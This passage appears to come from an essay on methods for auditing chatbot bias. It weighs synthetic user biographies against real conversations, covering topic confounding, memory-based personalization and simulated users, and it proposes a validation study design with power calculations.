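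This explanation would remove the concern that the model judges people by the group it takes them to belong to, but not the concern that some groups receive worse advice. A user who has been looking for work may have less bargaining power, but the salary questions already state the job, qualifications and place, which a job search doesn't change. Other effects have no obvious rationale. For example, the model was more likely to tell people to see a doctor if they had been talking about pets. Such an arbitrary error is a fault in the product for everyone, and it becomes a group disparity when one group talks about pets more often.

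The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding names and demographic details from the model will not help if the topic drives the advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried an instruction to ignore user characteristics, but it worked only for political questions. Keeping unrelated conversations out of the context should do more, though it would also remove some useful personalization.

The paper's title suggests more certainty about how much of the group gap topic explains than the results support. When the researchers added topic to the regressions, the influence of demographic traits fell by only about 14% on average. Part of the reason may be that most opening prompts in the second collection came from the researchers who built it, which left little room for groups to choose differently. The 22 topic clusters in PRISM are also coarse. The evidence that topic explains differences between conversations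 is good, but the evidence that it explains differences between groups is much weaker.

An auditor should adjust for topic when testing whether the model reacts to identity itself, but not when testing whether one group receives worse service, because the adjustment removes part of the difference being measured. A biography audit adjusts for topic automatically, since it gives every persona the same questions. Even if such an audit convincingly finds no difference, one group of real users could still receive worse service because of the topics they talk about.

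### Invented names on real requests

Eloundou and colleagues' study of names paired 1.1 million real requests from ChatGPT subscribers with names the researchers assigned. They found no significant differences in quality, which is good evidence that a name hardly affected ChatGPT's responses to ordinary requests. This does not show that women and men received equally good answers, because each request kept its author's subject and style whichever name accompanied it. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They used only the first message of each chat, since a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

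The way an audit presents a biography can also affect its results. OpenAI compared two ways of giving ChatGPT a user's name, through its memory and through Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Across 66 tasks, the rates of harmful gender stereotypes under the two methods correlated at 0.94, but the rates were about twice as high with memory. An audit that uses the wrong method may therefore correctly identify the tasks where stereotypes are most common but misjudge their rate by a factor of two.

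Custom Instructions also came with a system message telling the model that the profile is "not relevant to 99% of requests" and that it should acknowledge the profile only when a request directly concerns it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave their models no such guidance. Anyone repeating their experiment could easily add this message and see how much of the effect remains.

### When the simulation fits some groups better than others

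Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users were less accurate for some groups than for others. They compared model-simulated customers with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in tests of a retail assistant. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The assistant's success rate also changed by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the customer. Those tests used whole conversations instead of biographies, but in both cases an error that differs between groups distorts the comparison, while an equal error might still allow a fair estimate of the gap.

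Biographies written by a model may rely on stereotypes. Weeber and colleagues cite research in which models overused racial markers and culturally coded language when writing personas. An audit that uses such biographies measures how a model responds to a stereotype, and may overstate what real members of the group experience.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 persona studies from leading conferences and found that only 35% discussed in the main text whether their personas were representative. In 60%, the setting was entirely artificial and unlike normal chatbot use. The review also covers role-playing and studies that try to improve personalization, so these figures do not describe persona audits alone. The 35% figure may also overstate how many studies used representative personas, since a paper can discuss representativeness without achieving it.

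### What synthetic biographies are good for

Real conversations also have a serious weakness, because nobody assigns people to groups at random. Most Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, and most participants from Africa were Black, so Kearney and colleagues did not try to separate race from birthplace when they estimated the effect of birthplace. An auditor using synthetic biographies can change only the birthplace. Synthetic biographies are therefore better for identifying which detail causes a response, though auditors can learn more about how often that detail occurs from real conversations.

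Privacy is another reason to use invented users. Deleting names and explicit statements does not make a chat history anonymous, as Zaman and Garimella showed by recovering country and gender from the remaining text. Auditors can publish invented biographies in full, whereas publishing real histories exposes the participants and withholding them makes the audit hard to check.

Developers can also test with synthetic users before a product has any real ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers check for accuracy gaps between groups before adding stored memories to a system prompt. Unusual or exaggerated profiles are acceptable in such a stress test because the aim is to find failures, not to estimate how common they are.

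Biographies come closest to real use when an assistant keeps explicit facts about its users. Dash and colleagues print one memory entry about a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. A list of invented entries like this one is a realistic test of memory if it appears in the format and place that the product uses. Jimmy's first-person account of his schooling and whittling, placed directly before an exam question, is a much less realistic test. The content also has to be realistic. OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information such as race or religion unless the user asks, but 54% of the participants had at least one entry in a legally sensitive category, most often health.

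### A validation study

A validation study would measure the same group difference twice, once with real users and once with biographies. If the trait were education, for example, researchers would recruit consenting users of one chatbot, ask them about their schooling, first language, age and subscription, and set quotas so that people with little schooling are well represented. The survey by Wang and colleagues is a good starting point. They check whether memory is on, ask how many memories the account holds, offer a small bonus for sharing them, and direct everyone to the same model. Using the same model matters because paying users may otherwise have access to better ones.

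Each participant's questions would go to the model under four conditions.

| Condition | Wording | Information about the user | Who asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Standard | None | Researchers, from a new account |
| Memory | Standard | The participant's own memory | Participant |
| Natural | The participant's own | The participant's own memory | Participant |
| Synthetic | Standard | A biography | Researchers, from a new account |

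The biographies are supposed to predict the gap between education groups in the natural condition. Comparing that gap with the one in the memory condition shows how much wording contributes, and comparing the memory gap with the baseline gap shows how much stored information contributes. The baseline gap should be close to zero, since the model receives no information about the participants in that condition. If it is not, the likely cause is chance or a fault in the procedure.

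In the natural condition, participants would read a short description of a problem and ask about it in their own words. Coders who do not know the participant's education would check whether the message contains enough information to answer. Otherwise the study could mistake a poor answer to an incomplete question for unfair treatment. Participants should also ask their questions in random order, because the chatbot may store earlier questions in memory even if each question starts a new chat.

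The synthetic condition needs two sets of biographies. The first is the set used in the audit being examined. For the second, a writer who has not seen any of the model's answers would turn each participant's questionnaire into a biography. If only the second set predicts the real gap, the problem is in the audit's biographies, not in using biographies in general.

Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys, so each participant might ask 12 questions from a pool of 200, six in each wording. The model would receive the same questions with that participant's biography. If accuracy is near 90% and varies between users with a standard deviation of 3 points, 50 people per group would give the real gap a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points, which is enough to check for a gap of 25 points like Claude's. With 400 people per group, the interval would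 be ±1.7 points. Small differences in advice take more data to detect. With the variation that Neplenbroek and colleagues found for Gemma, detecting a salary gap of $360 with 80% power would take about 270 people per group, even if everyone asked 50 salary questions.

The main result would be the synthetic gap minus the real gap. Its confidence interval would come from resampling questions and participants, keeping each participant together with the matching biography. The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference between the gaps they would tolerate. As with different cues, a high correlation between the two sets of answers would not be a good substitute for this comparison.

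With results for several traits, outcomes and models, the researchers could also fit a line:

real gap = a + b × synthetic gap.

If the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, biographies predict real gaps accurately on average. If a is still 0 but b is 0.1, they exaggerate the gaps tenfold but may still show which problems deserve attention first. If b is near zero, they have no predictive value. Random error in the synthetic gaps pulls b toward zero, so the analysis has to correct for that error or use enough biographies to make it small.

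Even a precisely measured gap between real users with more and less schooling would not show that schooling caused it, because the two groups also differ in age, country and interests. With the participants' permission, researchers could place one person's stored memories before the questions of another person chosen at random. This would restore the control of a biography experiment while using text from real accounts.

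Two related projects cover parts of this design. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) provides a framework and public data for comparing simulated conversations with real ones, which would help if an audit used invented conversation histories instead of biographies. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) followed automated experiments on software development with a study of 20 people using ChatGPT's memory. The participants edited the chatbot's output to suit their own intentions, so such edits may remove part of a difference between responses before it affects anyone. A validation study could measure this by also recording what participants decide after reading the answer, such as the salary they would request.
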